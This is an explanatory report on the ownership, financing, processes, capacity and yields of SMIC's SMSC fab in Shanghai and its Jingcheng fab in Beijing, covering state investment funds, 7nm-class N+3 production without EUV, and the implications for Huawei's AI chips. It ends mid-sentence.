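# SMIC's Shanghai FinFET fab (SMSC) and its Jingcheng fab in Beijing

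## SMIC's two joint ventures and the state funds behind them

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC, 中芯国际) is China's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Founded in April 2000, it is headquartered in Shanghai, registered in the Cayman Islands, and listed on the Hong Kong and Shanghai stock exchanges. SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) ranks it second in the world among pure-play foundries, which sell no chips of their own. In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC had revenue of $3.19 billion, a third more than a year earlier, and ran its factories at 97.3% of capacity, according to company figures in 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) cites co-chief executive Zhao Haijun as saying that 90.8% of that revenue came from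 China.

Semiconductor Manufacturing South China Corporation (SMSC, 中芯南方, also called SMIC South) is the SMIC subsidiary that runs the group's most advanced production lines, in Shanghai. SMIC Jingcheng (中芯京城, "SMBC" in SMIC's English reports) is a newer subsidiary in Beijing, set up for 28-nanometre and older processes. SMIC runs both as joint ventures, and investment funds belonging to the Chinese state and to city governments put up much of the capital.

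### Basic terms

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, thin discs that each yield many chips. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres (nm). Smaller numbers mean newer generations, but they no longer match any measured dimension. At 14nm and below, SMIC uses FinFETs, which are transistors whose channel is a raised fin with the gate around it. SMIC calls its generations after 14nm N+1, N+2 and N+3, and N+2 is generally called 7nm-class.

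Lithography machines print the circuit patterns with light. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines for fine work use a wavelength of 193nm, and extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5nm. SMIC has no access to commercial EUV machines, so for its finest layers it relies on multiple patterning, which builds one fine layer from several coarser printing or etching steps. Each added step costs money and can introduce defects, which tend to lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

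A fab's size is usually measured in wafers per month, here 12-inch (300mm) wafers. SMIC instead reports capacity in 8-inch equivalents, counting each 12-inch wafer as 2.25 because it has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch wafer. Its reported capacity of 1.117 million 8-inch equivalents a month in the third quarter of 2026 is therefore equal to about 496,000 12-inch wafers, although some of its lines still run 8-inch wafers.

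### Why SMIC builds with partners

Most of the expense of a fab comes before its first sale. In 2025 SMIC added $8.2 billion of buildings and equipment on revenue of $9.3 billion. Accountants spread the price of each machine over its working life as depreciation, which the company must record whether or not the fab is full. In the third quarter of 2026, when SMIC's fabs were nearly full, depreciation and amortisation still made up about 42% of its cost of sales, by 凤凰网's calculation. A new fab has the same kind of charge but spreads it over far fewer wafers.

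The state fund subscribes part of the joint venture's registered capital and bears a corresponding part of any loss. Registered capital is the amount a Chinese company's owners commit to it, and it determines their shares. SMIC keeps control of the board and daily operations, so it consolidates the venture, counting all of the venture's revenue, machinery and debt in its own accounts. It shows the partners' portion of equity and profit separately, as "non-controlling interests".

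At the end of 2025, SMIC had five fab companies with substantial outside shareholders, including SMSC and Jingcheng. The outside shareholders' equity in the five came to $13.6 billion, almost half of the companies' combined net assets. During the year, the five companies spent a net $4.6 billion on investment and generated $1.8 billion from operations. New financing of $2.5 billion, including loans, covered most of the gap.

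It is less clear how much risk the partners take on for SMIC. The five companies earned $377 million in 2025, and four fifths of it, $303 million, belonged to the outside owners. SMSC accounts for much of that imbalance. SMIC reported SMSC's 2024 profit as RMB 3.93 billion, or about $550 million, in a Chinese-language filing, 中芯国际's *关于订立中芯南方新合资合同及新增资扩股协议暨关联交易的公告* (2025). All five companies together made $290 million that year, so the other four must have lost roughly $250 million between them, give or take the differences between Chinese and international accounting standards.

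SMIC's smallest stake is in SMSC, so most of that company's profit is attributed to the partners. SMIC owns more than half of each of the other four companies and bears most of their combined loss. On these figures, the joint-venture model has done more to reduce the capital SMIC has to put in than to reduce its losses. None of the five companies paid outside owners a dividend in 2024 or 2025, so the partners' profits were still on paper.

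By the third quarter of 2026 non-controlling interests were taking $223 million of the group's $651 million profit, about a third.

### The Big Fund and the city funds

The main partner is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund. It has three phases, and each is a separate company with its own shareholders. 中芯国际 lists them:

| Phase | Founded | Investors | Finance ministry's share | Other large holders |
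|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Big Fund I | September 2014 | 16 | 36.47% | CDB Capital 22.29%, China Tobacco 11.14%, Beijing E-Town 10.13% |
| Big Fund II | October 2019 | 28 | 11.02% | CDB Capital 10.78%, China Tobacco and four regional investors 7.35% each |
| Big Fund III | May 2024 | 19 | 17.44% | CDB Capital 10.47%, Shanghai Guosheng 8.72%, four state banks 6.25% each |

CDB Capital is an arm of China Development Bank, a state policy lender, and China Tobacco is the state cigarette monopoly. The large commercial banks are among the main holders only in the Big Fund's third phase. Sino IC Capital manages the first two phases, while the third manages itself. Huang Dengshan, a non-executive director of SMIC, is also a vice president of all three phases. He abstained when SMIC's board voted on the SMSC deal of December 2025.

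Shanghai has its own investment vehicles. The Shanghai Integrated Circuit Fund dates from 2016, and its second phase from 2020. Taixin Dingji, a company wholly owned by the city's state-asset regulator, and the Xiandao fund, a partnership owned almost entirely by city and district bodies, followed in 2024.

### Who owns SMSC

SMSC's owners have agreed three times to raise its registered capital. A 2018 agreement raised it from $210 million to $3.5 billion, and another in 2020 raised it to $6.5 billion. Big Fund II and the second Shanghai fund, both set up after 2018, subscribed $2.25 billion of the $3 billion added in 2020. On 29 December 2025, the owners and three new investors agreed to raise the capital to $10.077 billion.

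| Owner | Share before | Share after | New money pledged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SMIC (through SMIC Holdings) | 38.515% | 41.561% | $3.663bn |
| Big Fund I | 14.562% | 9.392% | none |
| Big Fund II | 23.077% | 14.885% | none |
| Big Fund III | none | 8.361% | $1.832bn |
| Shanghai IC Fund | 12.308% | 7.939% | none |
| Shanghai IC Fund II | 11.538% | 11.253% | $0.835bn |
| Taixin Dingji | none | 5.545% | $1.215bn |
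| Xiandao fund | none | 1.063% | $0.233bn |

SMIC's share rose even though three state investors joined, because SMIC itself pledged 47% of the new money and three of the older holders pledged nothing. The combined share of the Big Fund's phases fell from 37.6% to 32.6%, while that of Shanghai's investment vehicles rose from 23.8% to 25.8%.

SMIC still owns well under half of SMSC but controls it through the board, where it nominates four of the seven directors. Big Fund I, Big Fund II and Shanghai IC Fund II nominate one each. SMIC also nominates the chairman, its directors can veto certain major decisions, and the contract gives SMIC sole charge of daily operations.

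Big Fund III and Taixin Dingji got no seats on the board of directors for their $3 billion, but each nominates one member of the supervisory board, the separate body that oversees directors in a Chinese company. If an owner wants to sell to an outsider, the others generally have the right to buy first on the same terms.

### What the 2025 round cost

The investors pledged $7.778 billion, of which $3.577 billion counts as registered capital and the remaining $4.2 billion goes into SMSC's capital reserve. They are paying about $2.17 for each dollar of registered capital, which values the existing $6.5 billion at about $14.1 billion and the whole company, including the new money, at about $21.9 billion.

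SMSC's net assets were RMB 57.5 billion (roughly $8 billion) on 30 September 2025, so the price was around 1.7 times book value and about 25 times the 2024 profit. 中芯国际 describes the price as negotiated, starting from net assets and taking account of the industry and SMSC's performance. There was no auction or market price, and SMIC and state bodies were on every side of the negotiation, so the $14 billion is weak evidence of what an unconnected buyer would pay.

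Each investor had to pay 40% of its pledge by the end of 2025 and has until 31 December 2026 to pay the rest. SMIC has not disclosed what each investor paid, but its accounts are fairly strong evidence that they all paid the first 40%. SMIC reported in its annual report that it held 40.06% of SMSC at the end of 2025, slightly below the agreed 41.561%. If every investor had paid its first 40%, SMIC's share of the paid-in capital would be exactly 40.06%.

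SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) shows $1,792.7 million of new capital from outside owners across all its subsidiaries in the first half of 2026. Shanghai IC Fund II contributed $250.5 million, exactly 30% of its SMSC pledge. Big Fund II, which had pledged nothing to SMSC in this round, contributed $558.2 million. Subtracting Big Fund II's contribution leaves $1,234.5 million, which is 30% of the outside investors' total pledge to SMSC. Including earlier payments, these investors had very probably paid 70% of their pledges by the end of June, with about $1.2 billion still to come by the end of the year.

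SMIC says only that the money will lower SMSC's ratio of debt to assets and strengthen the group's finances. Outside observers usually infer that it will pay for more 7nm-class capacity. SMIC did not specify a process or capacity target in its announcement, but the payment terms lend this inference some support. Between the two deadlines, SMSC may call for the money early or in stages, depending on when it needs funds. This arrangement suits a company that expects equipment bills, whereas payment in full at the start would have improved the debt ratio sooner. Both explanations could be true, since a company with more equity can borrow more for machinery.

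### Who owns Jingcheng

Three investors founded Jingcheng in December 2020 with $5 billion of registered capital. SMIC took 51%, Big Fund II 24.49% and Beijing E-Town 24.51%. E-Town is the investment company of a development zone in south-east Beijing and owns part of the first and third phases of the Big Fund.

Jingcheng's registered capital was still $5 billion at the end of 2025, but SMIC by then reported its own share as 54.04%, without explaining the change. One of the partners may have given up part of its stake, but E-Town had not. SMIC's *Discloseable Transaction and Connected Transaction*, an announcement about another Beijing fab, still lists E-Town's stake in Jingcheng as 24.51% in late December 2025.

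Late payment by a partner is the likelier cause. The same table in the annual report evidently calculates SMIC's share of SMSC from paid-in capital, and that method would raise its share of Jingcheng if SMIC had paid in its capital before a partner did. If SMIC's full $2.55 billion is 54.04% of Jingcheng's paid-in capital, the total is about $4.72 billion, which would leave some $280 million outstanding. Part of the $558.2 million that Big Fund II paid into SMIC subsidiaries in early 2026 may have covered that amount, but SMIC does not name the subsidiaries that received it.

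### How a state fund gets its money out

A fund that gets no dividends from a fab needs another way to take its money out. SMIC provided one in June 2026, when it bought the 49% of Semiconductor Manufacturing North China (SMNC, or SMIC North) that it didn't already own. SMNC is an older Beijing fab company, founded in 2013. SMIC bought the stake from five state-linked investors for RMB 40.6 billion, about $6 billion, and paid entirely in new SMIC shares.

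The Big Fund's first phase was the largest seller, with 32% of SMNC. E-Town sold 5.75%, and three other Beijing investors sold the rest. An appraiser had valued all of SMNC at RMB 82.9 billion, nearly twice its net assets of RMB 41.8 billion. SMSC, the more advanced fab, was valued at a lower multiple of its net assets in the agreement signed on the same day, 29 December 2025.

The Big Fund did well from the exchange. Its 32% stake corresponded to $1.54 billion of SMNC's registered capital. In return it received 357 million Shanghai-listed SMIC shares at an agreed value of RMB 26.5 billion (about $3.9 billion), or RMB 74.20 a share. The shares closed at RMB 111.72 on 12 November 2026 (文, 2026, *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*), making the fund's new holding worth almost RMB 40 billion. The fund cannot sell these shares before 23 June 2027, but it has been reducing an older holding. SMIC reported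 that the fund's Hong Kong subsidiary held 158 million fewer SMIC shares at the end of June than at the start of the year.

SMIC's other shareholders bore the cost of the purchase. The new shares make up 6.4% of the enlarged company, and because SMIC's books valued the 49% stake at only $2.99 billion, SMIC charged the remaining $2.97 billion of the price against its reserves. In exchange, it now keeps all of SMNC's profit. *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record Star Market buyout* (Cao, 2026) cites Lu Kelin, founder of the consultancy Lukedao Tech, as saying that SMIC's main aim was to relieve its shortage of capacity. That is hard to reconcile with the deal, which added no wafers to SMIC's output because SMIC already ran SMNC and counted everything it produced.

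Cao's headline calls the Big Fund SMIC's "third-largest" shareholder, which matches SMIC's own list of top holders. That list starts with HKSCC Nominees, which holds Hong Kong shares on behalf of many investors. Excluding HKSCC Nominees and counting the Big Fund's Hong Kong and Shanghai shares together puts the fund second with 6.80%, behind the state-owned China Information and Communication Technology Group with 13.50%.

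SMNC and Jingcheng are separate companies that operate in Beijing, and the SMNC purchase did not include Jingcheng. E-Town sold its stake in SMNC but remains a shareholder in Jingcheng. SMIC could one day use a similar share swap to buy out its partners at Jingcheng or SMSC, but it has announced no such plan. Its interim report listed no further material investments or acquisitions in prospect as of 30 June 2026.

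## What the Shanghai fab makes, and how much

SMIC says almost nothing about what SMSC makes. SMIC's company profile on the Shanghai Stock Exchange website lists processes from 0.35 micron to 14nm and mentions a joint-venture fab "for advanced nodes" in Shanghai. Its December 2025 filing on the capital increase describes SMSC's business only as chip manufacturing, testing and related services.

SMIC's published research programme is no more informative. It spent $396 million on research and development in the first half of 2026 and listed seven continuing projects. Two are at 28nm, for low-leakage chips and for automotive controllers with built-in flash memory. The other five cover 65nm radio chips, 90nm and 8-inch power chips, 0.18-micron automotive memory and display drivers. The list contains nothing finer than 28nm, although by then Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, network equipment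 and AI chips, was selling phones with processors made on SMIC's N+3 process.

Most of what outsiders know comes from laboratories that buy a product, take out the chip and measure it under electron microscopes. A teardown can identify the foundry and the process, but not the building where the chip was made. Trivium China's *SMIC to expand 7nm capacity* (2026) calls SMSC the subsidiary that runs SMIC's 7nm process. But the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in April 2025 that SMIC was adding advanced capacity in Shenzhen and Beijing as well as Shanghai. SMSC is the most likely site of N+3 production, but SMIC has not confirmed this.

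### From 14nm to N+3

14nm is the smallest process that SMIC lists. It was also the most recent SMIC process that TechInsights, a Canadian teardown laboratory, had seen before 2022, according to its *SMIC’s Next Generation Process*. That year, TechInsights took apart a MinerVa Bitcoin-mining machine and found a SMIC chip with 7nm features.

Manners (2022) reported in *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs* that SMIC had already been shipping the chip for a year. TechInsights' first images suggested that its process was a close copy of the 7nm process used by Taiwan's TSMC, the leading foundry company. SMIC made no public comment, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s top chip maker SMIC may have achieved tech breakthrough, experts say*. The discovery surprised the industry less than the public. Clarke pointed out in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that specialists had long known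 customers were sending SMIC designs for this process.

*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) identifies the miner's process as N+1. Whether it deserved the name 7nm was disputed. eeNews Europe reported that TechInsights found "relaxed scaling", meaning that some features were larger than the name implies. A mining chip is also an easy first product, because it repeats one small circuit many times and needs little memory.

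In 2023, SMIC used N+2 to make a much more difficult chip, the Kirin 9000S processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights measured the chip at 107 square millimetres and concluded from its gate, fin and wiring dimensions that it had 7nm features. Huawei used N+2 again for the Kirin 9010 and 9020.

N+3 followed in late 2025 in the Mate 80 Pro Max's Kirin 9030 processor. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes it as a scaled-down version of the 7nm-class process, still significantly less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes. Six months later, Ahmad and Wagner published detailed measurements, using a cheap MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6 process for comparison. The N+2 figures below are calculated from the percentage changes they report.

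| Feature | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Height of a standard logic cell | 252nm | 228nm | 240nm |
| Distance between transistor gates | 63nm | 57nm | 57nm |
| Pitch of the lowest wiring layer | 40nm | 32.5nm | 40nm |
| Pitch of the third wiring layer | 42nm | 40nm | 40nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

Pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. The density figure for N+2 is calculated from the cell height and gate pitch, and it assumes that SMIC's cells otherwise have the same layout.

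By this measure, N+3 is slightly denser than N6, an improved version of TSMC's 7nm process that uses some EUV. Its lowest wiring layer is finer than the 36nm that Intel ships on 18A, a far newer process. Ahmad and Wagner warn against reading much into that number, since the lowest layer only connects transistors inside a cell. N+3 has about half the density of TSMC's N3P, the process for Nvidia's current Rubin AI chips. The gap in power use is larger in phone tests, where one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on 1 watt than the Kirin 9030's fastest core does on 4.5 watts.

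### Making a fine layer without EUV

The finest pitch that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light and on its numerical aperture, the range of angles over which the lens gathers light:

smallest pitch = 2 × k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The factor k cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure. An immersion machine puts water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. With 193nm light, the minimum pitch is then about 72nm, and fabs usually stay a little above it. Standard EUV machines use 13.5nm light and have an aperture of 0.33, which gives a minimum pitch of about 20nm. A single EUV exposure can therefore print the 32.5nm pitch of N+3's lowest wiring layer, but a single DUV exposure cannot.

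SMIC appears to use self-aligned quadruple patterning for this layer. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The lithography machine prints lines at a pitch of 130nm, and an etching machine turns them into ridges of a temporary material.
2. A deposition machine coats the ridges with a thin, even film. Etching removes the film from the flat surfaces and leaves it standing on both sides of every ridge.
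3. Another etch removes the ridges. Two thin walls now stand where each ridge was, so the pitch is 65nm.
4. The fab repeats the coating and etching with these walls as the new ridges, which halves the pitch again to 32.5nm.
5. Further exposures with separate masks, the plates that carry the pattern, mark where to cut the long lines into useful pieces. The fab then etches the pattern into the insulator and fills it with copper.

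Ahmad and Wagner found traces of this process in the finished chip. Its lines alternate in width, between 21.5nm and 24nm, as small errors in the two rounds of walls would cause. They infer that the transistor fins were made by the same fourfold method, starting from a printed pitch of 128nm. The next wiring layers, at 38nm and 40nm, need only one round of doubling.

Each extra round takes more time on the deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection machines, so a fab with the same equipment finishes fewer wafers. The fab also has to align each additional mask with the patterns already on the wafer to within a few nanometres. Small losses at each step add up. If 30 extra steps each ruined 0.5% of the chips, 14% would be lost by the end. EUV machines are expensive and have defects of their own, but replacing several steps with one exposure avoids much of this extra work and loss.

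Xie Zhifeng, a co-founder of SMIC, acknowledges in ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026) that the method makes production slower and more expensive. He considers it better suited to specialised batches than to high-volume consumer products. Huawei's phones, however, are high-volume consumer products.

TSMC used the same technique, DUV with quadruple patterning, to make its first 7nm chips in 2018, according to *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs*. It later moved to EUV, but SMIC has had to push DUV further. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 process could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, but the third wiring layer would probably need quadruple patterning too.

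### Four estimates of capacity

No outside estimate in circulation covers SMSC alone. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to reach nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month across its sites that year. The firm's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gave an estimate in September that it called conservative. Industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that SMIC was aiming for 50,000, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

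The lowest figure comes from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) summarises. Nikkei's sources put China's total output below 20,000 wafers, evidently per month.

| Who made it | Date | Wafers per month | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | April 2025 | nearly 50,000 in 2025 | SMIC's advanced lines in three cities |
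| CSIS, through Wccftech | 2025 | target of 50,000 by end of 2025 | SMIC, 7nm |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 45,000 at end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | all of SMIC, 7nm and below |
| Nikkei, through TrendForce | February 2026 | under 20,000, with a target of 100,000 in one to two years | all of China, 7nm and 5nm class |

The first three rows give similar figures, but they aren't three independent estimates, because two come from the same firm and the third is a target. Nikkei's figure is less than half as large, even though it covers more companies.

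Different definitions may explain part of the gap. SemiAnalysis estimates capacity, the wafers the installed equipment could process, while Nikkei's sources describe output. New machines take months to reach full speed, and a line planned for N+2 would finish fewer wafers if SMIC switched it to N+3, which requires extra patterning. SemiAnalysis and Nikkei's sources may also define "advanced" differently.

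SMIC's own utilisation figures cannot show whether idle capacity explains the gap between the two estimates. Capacity of 45,000 wafers is about 101,000 in 8-inch equivalents, or 9% of the 1.097 million that AnySilicon gives for the whole company in the second quarter of 2026. If the advanced lines had run at 44%, the rate that would reconcile the estimates, they would have lowered SMIC's average utilisation by only five percentage points. SMIC reported 93.7% for that quarter, so this is arithmetically possible. But it would be odd for SMIC to leave its scarcest lines more than half idle, so it seems more likely that production was slower than SemiAnalysis assumed or that Nikkei's sources undercounted.

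### Yield depends on the size of the chip

Estimates of yield are weaker still. A teardown starts from a chip that works, so it cannot count the ones that failed.

Wccftech cites CSIS for a 20% yield of fully functional chips at 7nm. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* doubts the same figure for the Ascend 910B, an earlier Huawei AI chip. It argues that production would make no financial sense at 20% and that the original reporter may have misunderstood the source. Patel and colleagues call SMIC's 7nm-class yields poor and assume they are lower than those of TSMC, Intel and Samsung.

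These figures mean little without the size of the chip, because defects land at random across a wafer and a larger chip is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the yield is e^(−A × D), where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of defects per unit of area. In an example from the research group Epoch AI, the Kirin 9020 has an area of 137 square millimetres and a yield of 70%, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre.

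At the same defect rate, the yield falls to 35% for a 400-square-millimetre chip and 18% for one of 665 square millimetres. The same production line can therefore have a good yield on phone processors and a poor one on large AI chips. Epoch AI's 70% is an assumption, but the comparison shows why a single "SMIC yield" is close to meaningless without the chip size.

Yield estimates also vary because sources define yield differently. Designers can often switch off a faulty part of a large chip and sell the rest, so counting only fully functional chips understates how many can be sold. Other counts include losses in packaging, when a factory joins the processor to its memory. Yields also tend to rise as engineers gain experience with a process, so a 2024 figure for N+2 is a poor guide to the current yield of N+2, or to that of N+3.

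Huawei's Ascend 910C of 2025 combines two dies, or pieces of silicon, of about 665 square millimetres each. Its Ascend 950 of 2026 uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI places the 950 on N+3 and says Huawei probably made the dies smaller to raise the yield.

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged in March that low yields would make N+3 unviable for data-centre AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei was already mass-producing the first version of the 950 at that point. The two views are closer than they seem, since TechInsights allowed that China might continue without commercial success. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* suggests smaller dies and advanced packaging as a way to achieve reasonable yields.

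### From wafers to AI chips

A rough calculation shows how much yield and die size matter:

good dies per year = wafers per month × dies per wafer × yield × 12

A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is πd²/4A − πd/√(2A), where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. A 300mm wafer holds about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres or 143 of 400.

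The table is an illustration, not an estimate of production. It assumes 10,000 wafers a month, with the reported 20% as the low yield and an arbitrary 50% as the high yield. Each finished chip needs two good dies.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Good dies a year at 20% yield | 1.92 million | 3.43 million |
| Finished chips a year at 20% yield | 0.96 million | 1.72 million |
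| Good dies a year at 50% yield | 4.80 million | 8.58 million |
| Finished chips a year at 50% yield | 2.40 million | 4.29 million |

The calculation ignores losses in packaging. It also gives both dies the same yield, which understates the advantage of the smaller one.

From 50,000 wafers a month and a 20% yield, CSIS calculated an output of 400,000 Ascend 910Cs a month, or 4.8 million a year, which matches the left-hand column. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei actually produced about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, many with dies made by TSMC.

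Something other than SMIC's wafers must have limited production, and both Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI point to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. Epoch AI estimates 1.07 million Ascend 950s for 2026, about three quarters of them in a version without HBM. Together they need 2.14 million good dies, which would take about 3,500 wafers a month at a yield of 35%, or about 6,200 at 20%. Even if Nikkei's low figure is right, the Ascend 950 would need less than a third of 20,000 wafers a month.

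### Who competes for the wafers

Huawei is the best-documented customer, and its phone processors and AI chips compete for the same production lines. At Epoch AI's assumed defect rate, one wafer yields about 310 Kirin 9030 processors or enough dies for 25 Ascend 950s. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that only a small share of SMIC's capacity went to Ascend because phone processors made better business sense.

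That argument looks weaker for the newer chip. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the HBM version of the 950, so 25 of them would bring in $500,000. The phone processors would have to sell for $1,600 each to match that. The Ascend price also covers memory and packaging, but the difference is so large that a memory shortage better explains why Huawei still uses wafers for phones.

Other designers want the same capacity. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill. Cambricon, which is popular with TikTok's owner, ByteDance, would probably benefit if Huawei moved production elsewhere. Alibaba's chip arm, T-Head, could also use SMIC's processes. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reported that SMIC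 has used the shortage to raise wafer prices.

More capacity is coming, but how much of it will be at SMSC is unclear. Observers including Trivium China expect SMSC's new capital to pay for 7nm expansion. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC will add capacity for 15,000 advanced wafers a month during 2026. According to AnySilicon, SMIC added capacity for about 8,000 12-inch wafers a month in the second quarter, across all its fabs and processes. At that rate it would add about 32,000 in a year, and about half of that would have to be on advanced lines to meet the forecast.

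The target of 100,000 wafers reported by Nikkei depends on other companies too. Design & Reuse's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) lists Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, alongside SMIC. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong's group on the government's instructions. Hua Hong expected to make only several thousand 7nm-class wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Huawei is also building its own fabs, but SMIC's lines remain the main source for now.

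### What SMSC's profit says about the advanced lines

SMSC made a profit of RMB 3.67 billion in 2023 and RMB 3.93 billion in 2024, according to its audited accounts. The company as a whole therefore covered its recorded costs, including depreciation, in both years, and did not need fresh capital merely to cover accounting losses. The return was modest, with the 2024 profit equal to about 7% of its net assets in September 2025.

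Profit at SMSC does not show that 7nm-class production is profitable by itself, because SMIC does not publish SMSC's revenue, its prices or the split between 14nm and the later processes. Customers without access to TSMC may pay far more per wafer than they would in an open market. Foundries usually charge by the wafer, and if SMSC does, Huawei bears most of the cost of chips that fail. SMSC could therefore make a healthy profit even with a very poor yield.

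The extent of state support is also unknown. SMIC's filing gives a single figure for SMSC's profit before and after tax in each year, so SMSC recorded no net income tax on a combined RMB 7.6 billion. The filing does not give the reason or the amount SMSC received in grants. At the standard Chinese corporate rate of 25%, tax on the 2024 profit would have been nearly RMB 1 billion.

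## The Jingcheng fab in Beijing

SMIC announced a budget, a capacity target and a range of processes for Jingcheng before construction began. It has disclosed far less about what has happened at the fab since then.

### From agreement to trial production

On 31 July 2020, SMIC announced that it would build the fab with the management committee of a development zone in south-east Beijing. Zhang (2020) reported the terms in *Chinese Chipmaker SMIC to Build USD7.6 Billion Beijing Plant*. The new company would focus on mature processes, meaning 28nm and older. A first phase costing $7.6 billion would make about 100,000 wafers a month, and a second would follow if demand justified it. Registered capital of $5 billion would cover about two thirds of the first phase, leaving $2.6 billion to raise in other ways, such as loans. Clarke reported in *SMIC, Beijing to build $7.6 billion wafer fab* that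 both parties wanted more investors. The Big Fund's second phase joined them.

The three owners set up the company on 7 December 2020, and building work started in January 2021. *SMIC builds $7.7 billion fab in Beijing* (Kang, 2021) described a first phase of about 240,000 square metres, including a production building called FAB3P1, with completion due in 2024.

In February 2023, co-chief executive Zhao Haijun told investors that "bottleneck equipment" was arriving late at the Jingcheng fab, according to Yuan in *China’s top chip maker SMIC postpones mass production of its new fab*. Zhao expected a delay of one or two quarters. When an investor asked in March whether slow trial production was the real cause, SMIC again blamed the late machines, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *SMIC postpones mass production due to delivery delay of bottleneck machines*. SMIC did not name the machines or their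 makers, but Yuan links the problem to US export controls. A fab needs every type of machine in the sequence to finish a wafer, so a few missing ones can hold up production even when the rest are installed.

SMIC's Beijing site was entering trial production at the time. That is compatible with completion in 2024, because chipmakers install machines in stages and make their first wafers long before a fab reaches full size. It is unclear when mass production began. Liang and Ke's *SMIC to launch four new 12-inch fabs after 2025* lists a Beijing fab among the four, but it also lists one in Shenzhen, where SMIC had started production by the end of 2022, so "launch" probably means full operation, not first production.

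Jingcheng was almost certainly a working factory by the end of 2025. SMIC's annual report listed it as one of six subsidiaries that must publish environmental information, alongside long-established fabs in Beijing, Tianjin and Shenzhen.

### How much it makes

SMIC reports capacity only for the whole group, so Jingcheng's output in 2025 and 2026 is not publicly known. The planned 100,000 wafers a month equal 225,000 8-inch equivalents, about a fifth of the group's capacity in the third quarter of 2026.

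Revenue figures suggest that Jingcheng was still short of that target in 2024. At SMIC's average price that year, 100,000 wafers a month would have brought in about $2.5 billion. SMIC's five part-owned fab companies had combined revenue of $5.4 billion. SMNC, the older Beijing fab, accounted for RMB 13 billion (about $1.8 billion), according to Yicai's *SMIC Gets First Regulatory Nod for Largest M&A in China's Wafer Foundry* (2026). If Jingcheng had met its target, only $1.1 billion would have remained for SMSC and two other companies, which is implausibly little given that SMSC alone made a profit of about $550 million. The estimate is rough, since Jingcheng's wafers may sell for less than the average and SMIC's subsidiaries may sell to one another at internal prices.

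Jingcheng is probably using most of its current capacity, however large that is. In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC's fabs together had room for only about 13,400 more 12-inch wafers a month. If Jingcheng's capacity has reached 100,000 wafers a month, at least 86% of it must be in use, even if all of that spare capacity is there.

The evidence that a second phase has begun is weak. Wu reported in *SMIC expands Beijing fab as capital spending holds steady in 2025* that SMIC would break ground on the second phase of its "Beijing wafer fab" early in 2025, at a cost of at least RMB 50 billion. The description fits Jingcheng, but SMIC has three fab companies in Beijing. The cost is also close to the RMB 49.7 billion that Kang gave for the original project in 2021, so it may be the original budget rather than a new one. Jingcheng's registered capital had not risen by the end of 2025, although a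 second phase on that scale would normally need new money from the owners. SMIC could still have started with loans or preparatory work.

### What 28nm chips are for

At 28nm, SMIC still uses flat transistors rather than finned ones. The finest wiring in a typical 28nm process has a pitch of about 90nm, which a DUV immersion machine can print in one exposure. Later generations put more transistors on each wafer, but they require fins, multiple patterning and more expensive chip designs. Many products gain too little from smaller transistors to justify the expense.

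When SMIC announced a similar fab in Tianjin, it named telecommunications, cars and consumer electronics as the markets, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker SMIC boosts expansion with US$7.5 billion investment*. AI servers also need many chips made on processes older than 28nm around their main processors, including power-management, specialty memory and controller chips. Ma cites Zhao as saying that AI-related demand for these chips grew faster than SMIC had expected in the third quarter of 2026.

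SMIC also has a legal reason to stop at 28nm, since the strictest US controls on logic-chip factories begin at the 16nm and 14nm generations. However, being on the Entity List complicates SMIC's purchases for any fab.

SMIC is developing two specialised versions of its 28nm process. SMIC reported progress on both in its 2026 interim report:
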